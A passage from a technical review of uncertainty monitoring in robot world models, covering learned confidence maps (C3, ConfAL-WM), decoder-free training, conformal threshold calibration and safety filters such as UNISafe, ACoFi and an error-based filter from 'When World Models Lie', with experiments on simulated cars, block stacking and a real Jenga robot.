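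The usual quality scores have the same weakness. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, which for this range of values is $-10\log_{10}$ of the mean squared error, would be 32.6 decibels for the image without the ball. *Mind the Gap* reports a similar score, 33.1 decibels, for its decoded predictions, so a score in this range can't show whether every small object is there.

*Dreaming* (2020) calls this problem "object vanishing" and gives examples from Dreamer. Zhang, Jelley and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, show a severe case in the video game Hollow Knight, where the world model STORM redrew the background accurately but lost both the player and the enemy. They mark the important objects in a few frames, use a pretrained network to track them, and give the world model features of each object along with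 the image. Across 26 Atari games, this raised STORM's average score from 114% to 135% of a human's. Nearly all the gain came from games in which the network could reliably find every important object.

Because of this neglect, training does little to make the encoder retain the ball, and a monitor that averages pixel errors hardly reacts when the ball disappears. An error map helps with the monitoring problem. In a simulated moon landing, Domberg and Schildbach averaged DreamerV3's decoded predictions over 16 steps and mapped their differences from the real images. After an unexpected push, the map showed where the spacecraft had left its predicted path. Later, when the spacecraft had drifted to a part of the screen that was rare in training, the decoded prediction left it out entirely.

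### C3 and learned confidence maps

Computing the error map requires the real future images. Mei and colleagues introduced C3 in December 2025 to predict such a map in advance. C3 adds a small network, called a probe, to a video model that predicts the consequences of a robot's actions. The probe takes the video model's internal features as input and estimates the probability that each number in the predicted video latent is accurate.

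The training target comes from recorded video. If $\hat z_i$ is one number in the predicted latent, $z^*_i$ is the encoder's value for the real video and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance, then the target is

$$y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |\hat z_i - z^*_i| \le \varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The probe outputs a confidence $q_i$, and one version is trained to minimize the Brier score, $(q_i - y_i)^2$. This is a proper scoring rule, so the expected score is best when the stated probability is the true one. If predictions of a certain kind are accurate 80% of the time, a confidence of 0.8 has an expected score of 0.16, while a confidence of 1 has a worse score of 0.2. Mei and colleagues trained versions with a single tolerance, with several error ranges, and with a tolerance the user can choose at run time. Training the probe doesn't change the video model.

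A probe trained this way has an advantage over ensemble disagreement because it learns from actual errors, including those that all the members would share.

Mei and colleagues tested C3 on two collections of real robot recordings. Bridge shows a small arm in 24 environments, and DROID shows a different arm in more varied scenes, recorded by several cameras. To measure calibration, they grouped predictions by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its predictions that were accurate. On DROID, the average gap was about 7 percentage points and the largest was 17. On Bridge, the probe was also well calibrated overall, though underconfident at very strict tolerances. In one example, the video model generated a green object that did not exist in the robot's gripper, and the probe assigned low confidence to that region.

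A well-calibrated probe can still fail to pick out the errors. If 90% of all predictions were accurate, a probe that always output 0.9 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the other 10%. The correlation between confidence and error was modest. On Bridge, it was −0.37 for the single-tolerance version and −0.17 for the adjustable one. On DROID, it was −0.15 for the adjustable version.

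As a baseline, Mei and colleagues generated several videos from the same model and used their variance as the uncertainty. Its correlation with error was 0.42, slightly stronger than C3's −0.36 in the same comparison. They call this baseline an approximate ensemble, but its members are samples from one network, so the result doesn't show how separately trained video models would perform. C3's clear advantage is that it takes less compute, since it needs only one generated video.

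The out-of-distribution test used 50 trajectories recorded on a real arm, ten for each of five changes: new background objects, new lighting, more clutter, unfamiliar target objects, and items such as a towel attached to the gripper. The average calibration gap was about 10 percentage points. Under extreme lighting, the video model recoloured the scene to look more like its training data, and the probe gave the recoloured regions low confidence. These results are encouraging for a small test, but they include only calibration scores and example maps, not how often the probe detects unfamiliar scenes. The theoretical guarantee covers only the training distribution. Outside it, as with an RSSM's prior, the result depends on how the network extrapolates.

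C3's maps don't distinguish between causes of error. A region with low confidence might have several possible futures, or the model might have too little data about it. *Decoupled Drift-Diffusion World Models for Consistent Future Frame Prediction* (Arapin, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains a map of only the first kind of uncertainty, called aleatoric, which is high in places such as a surface about to come into view. The model samples details in those places and keeps to a single prediction elsewhere.

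### ConfAL-WM and the choice of training data

More data helps only in the second case, so the difference matters when confidence guides data collection. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) adapt C3's probe for this purpose in *ConfAL-WM*. Their world model, EVAC, is a diffusion model with 2.3 billion parameters, and the probe has about 8 million. The probe reads features from the later blocks of EVAC's denoising network. These are called decoder blocks, but they are part of the network that predicts the future latent, not the decoder that turns latents into images.

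The probe divides each predicted frame into a grid of 20 by 32 patches and estimates whether the average latent error in each patch is below a threshold. During training, the threshold varies at random between the 10th and 90th percentiles of recent errors, so nobody has to set its scale by hand.

Liu and colleagues used the probe to adapt EVAC to 50 tasks with a two-armed robot. They first trained the probe and a preliminary version of EVAC on 6,248 recordings. They then used the probe to score example recordings from each task and gave tasks with lower average confidence a larger share of 7,298 new recordings, which they chose at random within each task. Finally, they trained the original EVAC on the chosen recordings.

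The probe ranked errors moderately well, with a rank correlation between predicted risk and latent error of 0.54 for patches and about 0.59 for whole frames and tasks. Its maps were less precise, since the 5% of patches it rated riskiest included only about 22% of the 5% with the largest errors. The probe was also overconfident about the latents of generated videos. This may be because it learned from the errors of single denoising steps, while a generated video goes through many. But C3 also learned from single-step errors and was well calibrated, so this can't be the whole explanation.

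The next table compares single training runs with the same budget. All scores lie between 0 and 1, and higher is better:

| Measure | Random choice | Recordings with the largest actual errors | Task shares set by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image quality (PSNR) | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Scene consistency | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Plausible interactions | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Match to the robot's path | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
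| Agreement of text descriptions | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

Selecting recordings by confidence did better than selecting them by actual error on eight of nine measures, which is odd if confidence is useful because it estimates error. This is probably because the largest errors cluster in a few tasks, while the confidence-based shares keep some recordings from every task. The random baseline also looks unusually weak, because on most measures it scored below the preliminary model, which had trained on fewer recordings. The experiment supports choosing data by task difficulty, but it is only weak evidence that the confidence maps are accurate.

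Liu and colleagues also used the maps to give uncertain frames and patches more weight in training. This slightly improved image quality but reduced scene consistency and the accuracy of the robot's motion.

### When the encoder supplies the right answer

C3 and ConfAL-WM both take the encoder's latent for the real video as the correct answer, so a detail that the encoder drops can't make a prediction count as wrong.

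Suppose an inspection robot films a gauge, and the encoder blurs its digits so that 3 and 8 get the same latent. The video model predicts a 3, but the real gauge shows an 8. The latent error is zero, so the training target is 1 and the probe is trained to output high confidence. More training data wouldn't change this, because every new recording would pass through the same encoder.

Pretrained image encoders do lose such details. *TokBench* (2025) tested whether standard programs could still read text and recognize faces after an image had passed through an encoder and decoder. Modern encoders preserved small text and small faces poorly, and the usual image-quality scores didn't reflect the damage. *RoAR-VAE* (2026) uses these tests alongside the usual scores.

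The premise is much safer for large, clearly visible errors, such as an invented object in the gripper. These encoders learned to reconstruct varied images, and Mei and colleagues found that latent error correlated fairly strongly with two standard measures of image difference (−0.54 and 0.73, with the expected signs). Liu and colleagues also compared their risk maps with pixel errors, and the worst patches matched slightly less well than they did in the latent space. Pixel error is a more independent reference, but the digits on a gauge contribute little to it. A better check would be to run a digit reader on the original video and on its reconstruction. If the readings differ, the confidence map can't show whether the gauge is right.

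### What a model loses without an image decoder

Models that train without an image decoder have no reconstruction error to monitor, and nobody can look at their predictions directly, but the background no longer dominates training. *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) removes DreamerV3's image decoder but keeps its predictors of reward and of whether the episode continues. A new loss pushes each feature computed from the latent to correlate with the matching feature of the encoded image and not with the others. This keeps the latent from becoming constant, because a constant latent couldn't correlate with anything.

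R2-Dreamer performed about as well as DreamerV3 on standard tasks and trained 1.59 times faster. It did substantially better on versions of the tasks with tiny objects, such as a target a third of its normal size. The tiny-object result supports the argument about pixel error, although dropping reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the latent keeps what matters. *StarWM* (2026) warns that objectives without reconstruction can lose key information, and proposes reconstructing only the regions that a learned attention map selects. The map's 8 by 8 cells can be too coarse for very small objects.

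### Decoders attached afterwards

One can still train a decoder after the world model is finished and frozen. Maes and colleagues did this for LeWM and recovered the overall scene from a latent of 192 numbers, but missed some fine details, such as the angle of the robot's gripper. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trained image decoders on the much larger features of V-JEPA 2 and DINOv2 to visualize its plans. A poor image doesn't prove that the latent lacks the information, because the decoder may be too small or trained on too little data.

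A state decoder outputs physical quantities such as positions, so a small object counts as much as a large one and errors are in centimetres. *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models* (2026) trains small networks to recover the positions of a gripper and a cube from frozen latents. For LeWM on Push-T, the correlation between the block's true and recovered angles was 0.90 with a linear decoder and 0.99 with a nonlinear one. The latent contained the angle, but partly in a form a linear decoder couldn't use.

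Training a state decoder requires measurements, usually from a simulator or a laboratory. These measurements can also show when states that differ in important ways share a latent. If boxes of 1 kg and 5 kg are equally common and share a latent, a decoder trained on squared error will output 3 kg for both and be wrong by 2 kg every time. An ensemble of such decoders would agree on 3 kg, so decoder uncertainty would be low. The problem can be detected by comparing the output with the measured masses, or by training a decoder that also predicts the spread, which would learn a standard deviation of 2 kg.

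Reward and failure decoders predict only what the agent needs for its task, so their labels are simpler. The failure decoders in Kim and colleagues' wax experiment were classifiers, and they couldn't recover a temperature that the latent didn't contain. Failure decoders also learn only the kinds of failure in their training data. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) therefore combines two signals for a robot that reads gauges. A classifier recognizes known failures, such as systematic misreadings, so the robot can choose a suitable correction. A score based on the world model's prediction errors covers conditions missing from the classifier's training data, but it doesn't identify a correction.

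## Calibrated thresholds and what they guarantee

To act on uncertainty scores, a robot needs a threshold above which a score is too high. Conformal calibration chooses this threshold from recorded data, without assuming a shape for the scores' distribution. Seo and colleagues use it in UNISafe to set a limit on the Jensen–Rényi divergence of a separate ensemble, and they train the safety filter to avoid actions that would push the divergence above that limit. The calibration limits false alarms on familiar data, but not missed detections on unfamiliar data or errors in predictions that score below the threshold.

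### From recordings to a threshold

The calibration recordings come from the same source as the training data, but the networks haven't trained on them. Steps within a recording aren't independent, so Seo and colleagues reduce each recording to one score, the uncertainty that only a small share $\beta$ of its steps exceed. In a recording of 100 steps with $\beta = 5\%$, the score is the 95th smallest uncertainty.

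If there are $N$ recordings and $\alpha$ is the acceptable rate of false alarms, the threshold $\hat\epsilon$ is the score with rank

$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(N+1) \rceil$$

counting from the smallest. With 99 recordings and $\alpha = 10\%$, $k$ is $0.9 \times 100 = 90$, so the 90th smallest score becomes the threshold.

Now suppose that the robot produces a new trajectory from the same distribution. Its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks among the old and new scores together. It exceeds the threshold only if it is one of the ten largest, which has a probability of 10%. If $u_t$ is the uncertainty at step $t$ of the new trajectory, the exact guarantee is

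$$\Pr\Big(\text{share of steps with } u_t \le \hat\epsilon \;\text{ is at least }\; 1-\beta\Big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The guarantee therefore allows two kinds of false alarm. Up to a share $\beta$ of the steps in an ordinary trajectory may exceed the threshold, and in a share $\alpha$ of trajectories, more than $\beta$ of the steps may exceed it. Setting $\beta$ to zero would remove the first kind, but Seo and colleagues found that this raised the threshold so much that it missed many unfamiliar transitions.

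The probability is also an average over possible sets of calibration recordings. With 99 recordings, the true rate varies from set to set around 90%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. UNISafe's experiment on a real robot used only 30 recordings, for which the standard deviation is about 5 points.

### False alarms and missed detections

A monitor that ignored the latent and used a random number as its score at each step would satisfy the same guarantee. It would accept most familiar transitions and the same proportion of unfamiliar ones. The score alone determines how many unfamiliar transitions a threshold catches, and only experiments can measure this.

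Calibration doesn't catch errors that the ensemble members share. If the members agree closely in every calibration recording but are all wrong by 5 cm, the threshold will be low and new predictions with the same error will pass. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a world model's predictions can be imprecise or biased even on transitions that their test classifies as familiar.

They also argue that a score above the threshold reliably identifies an unfamiliar transition, because such scores are rare on familiar data. Whether it does depends on how common unfamiliar situations are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 trajectories are unfamiliar and the monitor detects all of them. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, it also flags 99 of the 990 familiar ones, so only about 9% of the flagged trajectories are unfamiliar.

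Limiting missed detections requires labelled examples of what the monitor should detect. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user show the robot an image of a situation to avoid. The filter then measures how similar the current latent is to that image's latent. The researchers calibrate the similarity threshold on pairs of situations labelled as similar. The same ranking rule limits the share of such pairs that the test misses, much as Kim and colleagues limited missed spills in their rice experiment.

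Calibrating a threshold on examples works for failures people can show in advance, but nobody has a representative sample of everything a robot might find unfamiliar. Even in *AnySafe*, the guarantee covers only the similarity measure. The filter applies the threshold to a learned estimate of future safety, and Agrawal and colleagues assume that the errors in this estimate are small.

### How high uncertainty becomes a failure

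An alarm alone doesn't give the robot a safe action. UNISafe therefore treats a transition with high uncertainty as a failure, in the same way as a collapsed tower. Let $\ell(z)$ be a classifier's safety score for a latent, which is negative when the classifier sees a failure. UNISafe combines it with the threshold:

$$m(z,u) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\hat\epsilon - u)\big\}$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. If $\kappa = 1$, the threshold is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 0.8, then $m$ is at most −0.3, however safe the predicted latent looks to the classifier.

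The filter then has to look ahead, because a robot can be in a familiar situation from which every action leads somewhere dangerous. It does this by Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, a method from control theory that computes how close to failure a system will come if it always takes the safest action. Leaving out a discount factor used in training, this value satisfies

$$V_t = \min\big\{m_t,\; \max_a V_{t+1}\big\}$$

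Suppose a robot has pulled a block halfway out of a tower, and $m$ is 0.7. If pulling straight leads to a value of 0.6 and pulling sideways leads to −0.3, the current value is 0.6. If the robot has already tilted the block so far that its best action leads to −0.3, the current value is −0.3, and the situation counts as unsafe even though nothing uncertain has happened yet.

UNISafe learns the value and a backup policy by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts of up to 20 steps for a car and 30 for a robot arm. During operation, a task policy or a human operator proposes an action. The filter allows the action if the action's uncertainty is below the threshold and the value of the predicted next latent is above a small margin. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

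In *Biased Dreams*, disagreement was high at unfamiliar starts but soon fell to normal levels. Because the formula takes the minimum score along the rollout, an early uncertain step still counts, even in a long rollout. The minimum can't help with rollouts that start from familiar latents and drift without any disagreement.

### A car that jumps out of danger

Seo and colleagues illustrate the need for such a filter with a simulated car that has to avoid a circle and a rectangle. The training data never show the car inside the rectangle. When the world model simulates driving into it, the predicted car jumps to a safe place elsewhere on the map. A filter trained on this rollout would treat driving into the rectangle as harmless.

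The latent after the jump is familiar, so a test that checks only whether the predicted latent is common will not flag it. UNISafe's ensemble scores transitions rather than latents because the combination of the earlier latent and the action is unusual.

To compare detectors, the researchers trained on 1,000 car runs that never entered a forbidden area, so every failure was unfamiliar. They calibrated each detector on the same 500 recordings, trained a safety filter with it and compared the filter's classification of states with the exact solution. In the next table, the true-positive rate is the share of safe states that the filter accepts, and the true-negative rate is the share of unsafe states that it flags. The last column gives the share of simulated drives that stayed safe under the backup policy:

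| Uncertainty signal | True-positive rate | True-negative rate | Safe drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of the latent alone | 0.99 | 0.56 | 64% |
| Density of latent and action together | 0.98 | 0.87 | 77% |
| Largest noise predicted by any member | 0.78 | 0.88 | 79% |
| Variance of the members' means | 0.88 | 0.97 | 94% |
| Ensemble inside the RSSM, as in LOMPO | 0.85 | 0.98 | 93% |
| Jensen–Rényi divergence | 0.93 | 0.95 | 97% |

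The density test detected unsafe states much better when it included the action. The Jensen–Rényi divergence had the best balance, but it was only slightly better than the simple variance, probably because the car's motion has little randomness to separate from epistemic uncertainty.

The threshold mattered more than the choice between these two signals. Raising it by 0.3 cut the true-negative rate of the Jensen–Rényi filter from 0.95 to 0.43, and lowering it by 0.3 cut the true-positive rate from 0.93 to 0.85. Calibration happened to find a good threshold here, but it used no unsafe examples, so the guarantee would have held even if that threshold had failed to catch them.

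In a second experiment, the car had to avoid a circular obstacle, and the data included 50 random runs, a few of which hit it. LatentSafe, a filter that ignored uncertainty, accepted 30% of the unsafe states, while UNISafe accepted 5%. Across all roughly 10,000 safe starting states, the two backup policies did about equally well, keeping 98% and 97% of drives safe. But in the 181 starts where the car was pointing at the obstacle, UNISafe kept 82% of drives safe and LatentSafe kept 63%.

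UNISafe's advantage also depended on how well the data covered failures. With ten random runs, its balanced accuracy (the average of the two rates in the table) was 0.93 and LatentSafe's was 0.79. With 500 or more, both reached 0.97. The car task is easier than a real one because the researchers used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside the map, where the car was safe but the model had no data.

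### Pulling a block from a stack

In the next task, a simulated robot arm with two cameras had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while the top block stayed on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 3,000 recordings, calibrated the threshold on 100 with both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at 5%, and tested the filters from 1,000 random starts.

Without a filter, a Dreamer policy succeeded in 58% of trials, failed in 41% and ran out of time in 1%. With LatentSafe, it succeeded in 68%, failed in 30% and again left 1% unfinished. With UNISafe, success rose to 72% and failures fell to 20%, but 8% of trials remained unfinished. The researchers also tested a diffusion policy, which learns to imitate successful recordings, and a harder version of the task with blocks of varied size, weight and friction:

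| Task policy and blocks | No filter: failed / unfinished | LatentSafe: failed / unfinished | UNISafe: failed / unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer, ordinary blocks | 41% / 1% | 30% / 1% | 20% / 8% |
| Diffusion, ordinary blocks | 44% / 4% | 51% / 7% | 15% / 28% |
| Dreamer, varied blocks | 52% / 0% | 49% / 0% | 22% / 14% |
| Diffusion, varied blocks | 58% / 25% | 62% / 20% | 31% / 31% |

UNISafe had the fewest failures in all four cases, while the diffusion policy failed more often with LatentSafe than with no filter. But many of the failures UNISafe prevented became timeouts instead of successes. With the diffusion policy and ordinary blocks, UNISafe cut the failure rate by 29 percentage points, but timeouts rose by 24 points and successes by only 5. Whether this is an improvement overall depends on how harmful a dropped block is.

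The choice of score also affects this trade-off. A version of UNISafe that used the variance of the ensemble members' means had a slightly lower failure rate with the Dreamer policy (18%), but left 28% of trials unfinished and succeeded less often than the unfiltered policy. This fits the argument that variance doesn't separate noise from the model's lack of knowledge, because contact between blocks is harder to predict than the motion of a car.

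These results also show that the calibration level is a poor guide to how often the whole system fails or intervenes. The threshold was set at 5%, but a fifth of the trials failed and the filter overrode about 38% of the actions. The failure rate also depends on the world model, the classifier and the learned value, and the filter can intervene when the value is low even if the ensemble raises no false alarm.

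Treating uncertainty as a failure worked much better than subtracting it from the reward. Seo and colleagues trained a policy with LOMPO, using their own uncertainty score as the penalty, and it failed in 63% of trials with ordinary blocks and 95% with varied ones. Adding the UNISafe filter to the same policy reduced these rates to 26% and 36%. A policy trained with a reward penalty can still take a risky step if the expected gain is large enough, whereas a single step below zero keeps the filter's value below zero regardless of what follows.

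### Jenga on a real robot

The last experiment used a real robot arm that had to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The training data contained 480 successful attempts, 90 collapses and 150 recordings of random movements without contact, so it lacked most of the ways a tower can fall.

Seo and colleagues replayed the actions from 50 attempts that had ended in a collapse and let each filter intervene. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with LatentSafe and 8% with UNISafe. LatentSafe even had a stricter value margin, 0.2 instead of 0.05, because its values were generally too optimistic.

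That is a large difference on real hardware, and the best evidence that the calibrated score detects something dangerous. But every replayed attempt had originally failed, so an overcautious filter would have done well too. The researchers describe a human operator who could still play freely under the filter, which suggests it wasn't extremely cautious, but they don't report how often it intervened unnecessarily. They also kept the arrangement of the tower fixed, apart from small variations in the blocks' positions.

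### Randomness

Seo and colleagues note that UNISafe assumes the robot starts in a familiar and safe state and encounters no unknown disturbances or visual distractions. They also note that the ensemble is separate from the world model, so its uncertainty may differ from the model's. Finally, the filter evaluates actions by their average outcome, so it can accept an action that usually works but sometimes fails.

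LUCID plans against the worst plausible outcome rather than the average one. Seo and Bajcsy use conformal calibration to limit how far its adversary may change the predicted distribution. For the simulated car, they computed the surprise at every step of 1,000 held-out recordings, took the largest value from each recording, and used these values to set the limit at a 1% error level. In a new trajectory under familiar conditions, the surprise stays within the limit at every step with a probability of at least 99%.

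This guarantee is more informative about predictions than UNISafe's, because surprise compares the prediction with the encoding of the actual observation. The filter's errors also depended on the size of the limit. On the car whose steering randomly reverses, halving the limit raised the share of unsafe states the filter missed from 4.6% to 13.6%, while doubling it raised the share of safe states the filter refused from 3.7% to 12.6%. When random pushes moved the car instead, doubling the limit made the filter refuse 73% of safe states.

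The guarantee still holds only for data like the calibration recordings, and only on average over situations. Seo and Bajcsy add that it may weaken as the adversary steers imagined rollouts away from those recordings. Even on familiar data, a filter can perform well on average but poorly in some situations. In the maze used by Mootz and colleagues, a filter met its overall target while accepting many actions that hit the block.

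### Adjusting the threshold during operation

UNISafe fixes its threshold before the robot starts work. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) argue in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* that a fixed threshold can keep a robot out of unfamiliar but harmless regions. Their method, ACoFi, starts with an ordinary safety filter and makes it more cautious when the filter's predictions turn out too optimistic. If the filter gives an action a safety value of 0.5 and the estimate drops to 0.3 after the next image, the error is 0.2. ACoFi subtracts a high quantile of such errors from the value of the next proposed action before deciding whether to allow it.

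It chooses the quantile by adaptive conformal inference. Let $\rho$ be the target rate of misses, meaning steps at which the error exceeds the allowance, and $\rho_t$ the rate that the method currently uses. After every step,

$$\rho_{t+1} = \rho_t + \lambda(\rho - \text{miss}_t)$$

where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With $\rho = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.04 and makes the filter more cautious, while each success raises it by 0.01. The two balance when one step in five is a miss. In the long run, the rate of misses approaches 20% even if the data change in arbitrary ways, so the method doesn't need new situations to resemble the calibration recordings.

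Huriot and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that had to reach goals while avoiding obstacles. A filter with a fixed threshold had a negative safety value on 140 of 1,000 steps, while ACoFi with a target of 20% had one on 36. But with either filter, the car reached only about 1.2 goals per run on average, compared with 5.9 without a filter. The negative values come from a learned safety estimate and aren't counts of collisions, so the result depends on that estimate being roughly right.

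### A slippery road that the ensemble can't see

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) show how both methods can fail. They trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The members of UNISafe's ensemble had learned only the normal speed and their predictions agreed, so the score was about the same inside the zone as outside and stayed below the calibrated threshold until the car crashed. ACoFi's score was zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, because the safety value had been learned from the same incorrect model and remained consistent with itself.

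Their own method uses the prediction error of the deployed model, which avoids the problem of a separate ensemble. After each image, it measures the distance between the predicted latent and the latent encoded from that image. Adaptive conformal inference turns the recent errors into a radius, and the filter searches within that radius of the next predicted latent for the lowest safety value. If the predicted latent has a value of 0.4 but another latent within the radius has a value of −0.1, the filter intervenes. On the slippery road, the error rose at once and the car turned away in time.

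A fixed cap on the radius keeps the search from reaching meaningless latents. Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often the error can exceed the capped radius, but it is weak for short runs. With the settings from their robot-arm simulation, the bound guarantees, with a probability of at least 95%, that the error exceeds the capped radius in at most 47% of the steps in a 100-step episode. The bound covers only latent errors, so it does not directly limit how often accidents happen.

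The experiments are more encouraging. A simulated arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the researchers changed the model's time step or delayed its images, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled, because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar. The new method succeeded more often than any other filter and failed far less often than LatentSafe or ACoFi.

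The methods were tested in 480 runs on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the arm suddenly jerked, both UNISafe and the new method prevented many failures, UNISafe because its ensemble flagged the action as unusual. When images were delayed by ten steps, the best older filter rescued only half as many attempts as the new method. Cao and Bansal suggest that the ensemble reacts too little because a delayed image still looks familiar.

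A filter that relies on observed error can respond only after a prediction has failed, whereas UNISafe can reject an unfamiliar action before the robot tries it. If the camera were knocked, the latent error would be large for only one step. The new method would then become less strict even though the encoder was still wrong.

Cao and Bansal point out a further problem with the part of their guarantee that relies on calibration recordings. When a filter intervenes, the robot makes recovery movements that may not occur in those recordings, so new trajectories no longer come from the same distribution as the recordings. UNISafe has the same problem.

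### Unfamiliar starts and changed images

If the robot starts in an unfamiliar state, even the backup policy may act unpredictably. Seo and colleagues therefore propose that the robot stop and ask for help when the task policy's action is unsafe and the backup action's uncertainty is also above the threshold.

They tested this rule on the Jenga robot with altered images. When they changed the colour of the target block, uncertainty stayed below the threshold and the filter continued to correct unsafe actions. With much larger visual changes, uncertainty exceeded the threshold and the robot stopped. These are individual examples without detection rates, but they show that the ensemble can sometimes detect a change in appearance.

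The rule can't help after feature collapse, because the backup action will then look certain and the robot will continue. The main experiments on LUCID, ACoFi and the method of Cao and Bansal change the physics, the timing or the robot's actions, but not colours or lighting, so they leave UNISafe's assumption about visual distractions largely untested.
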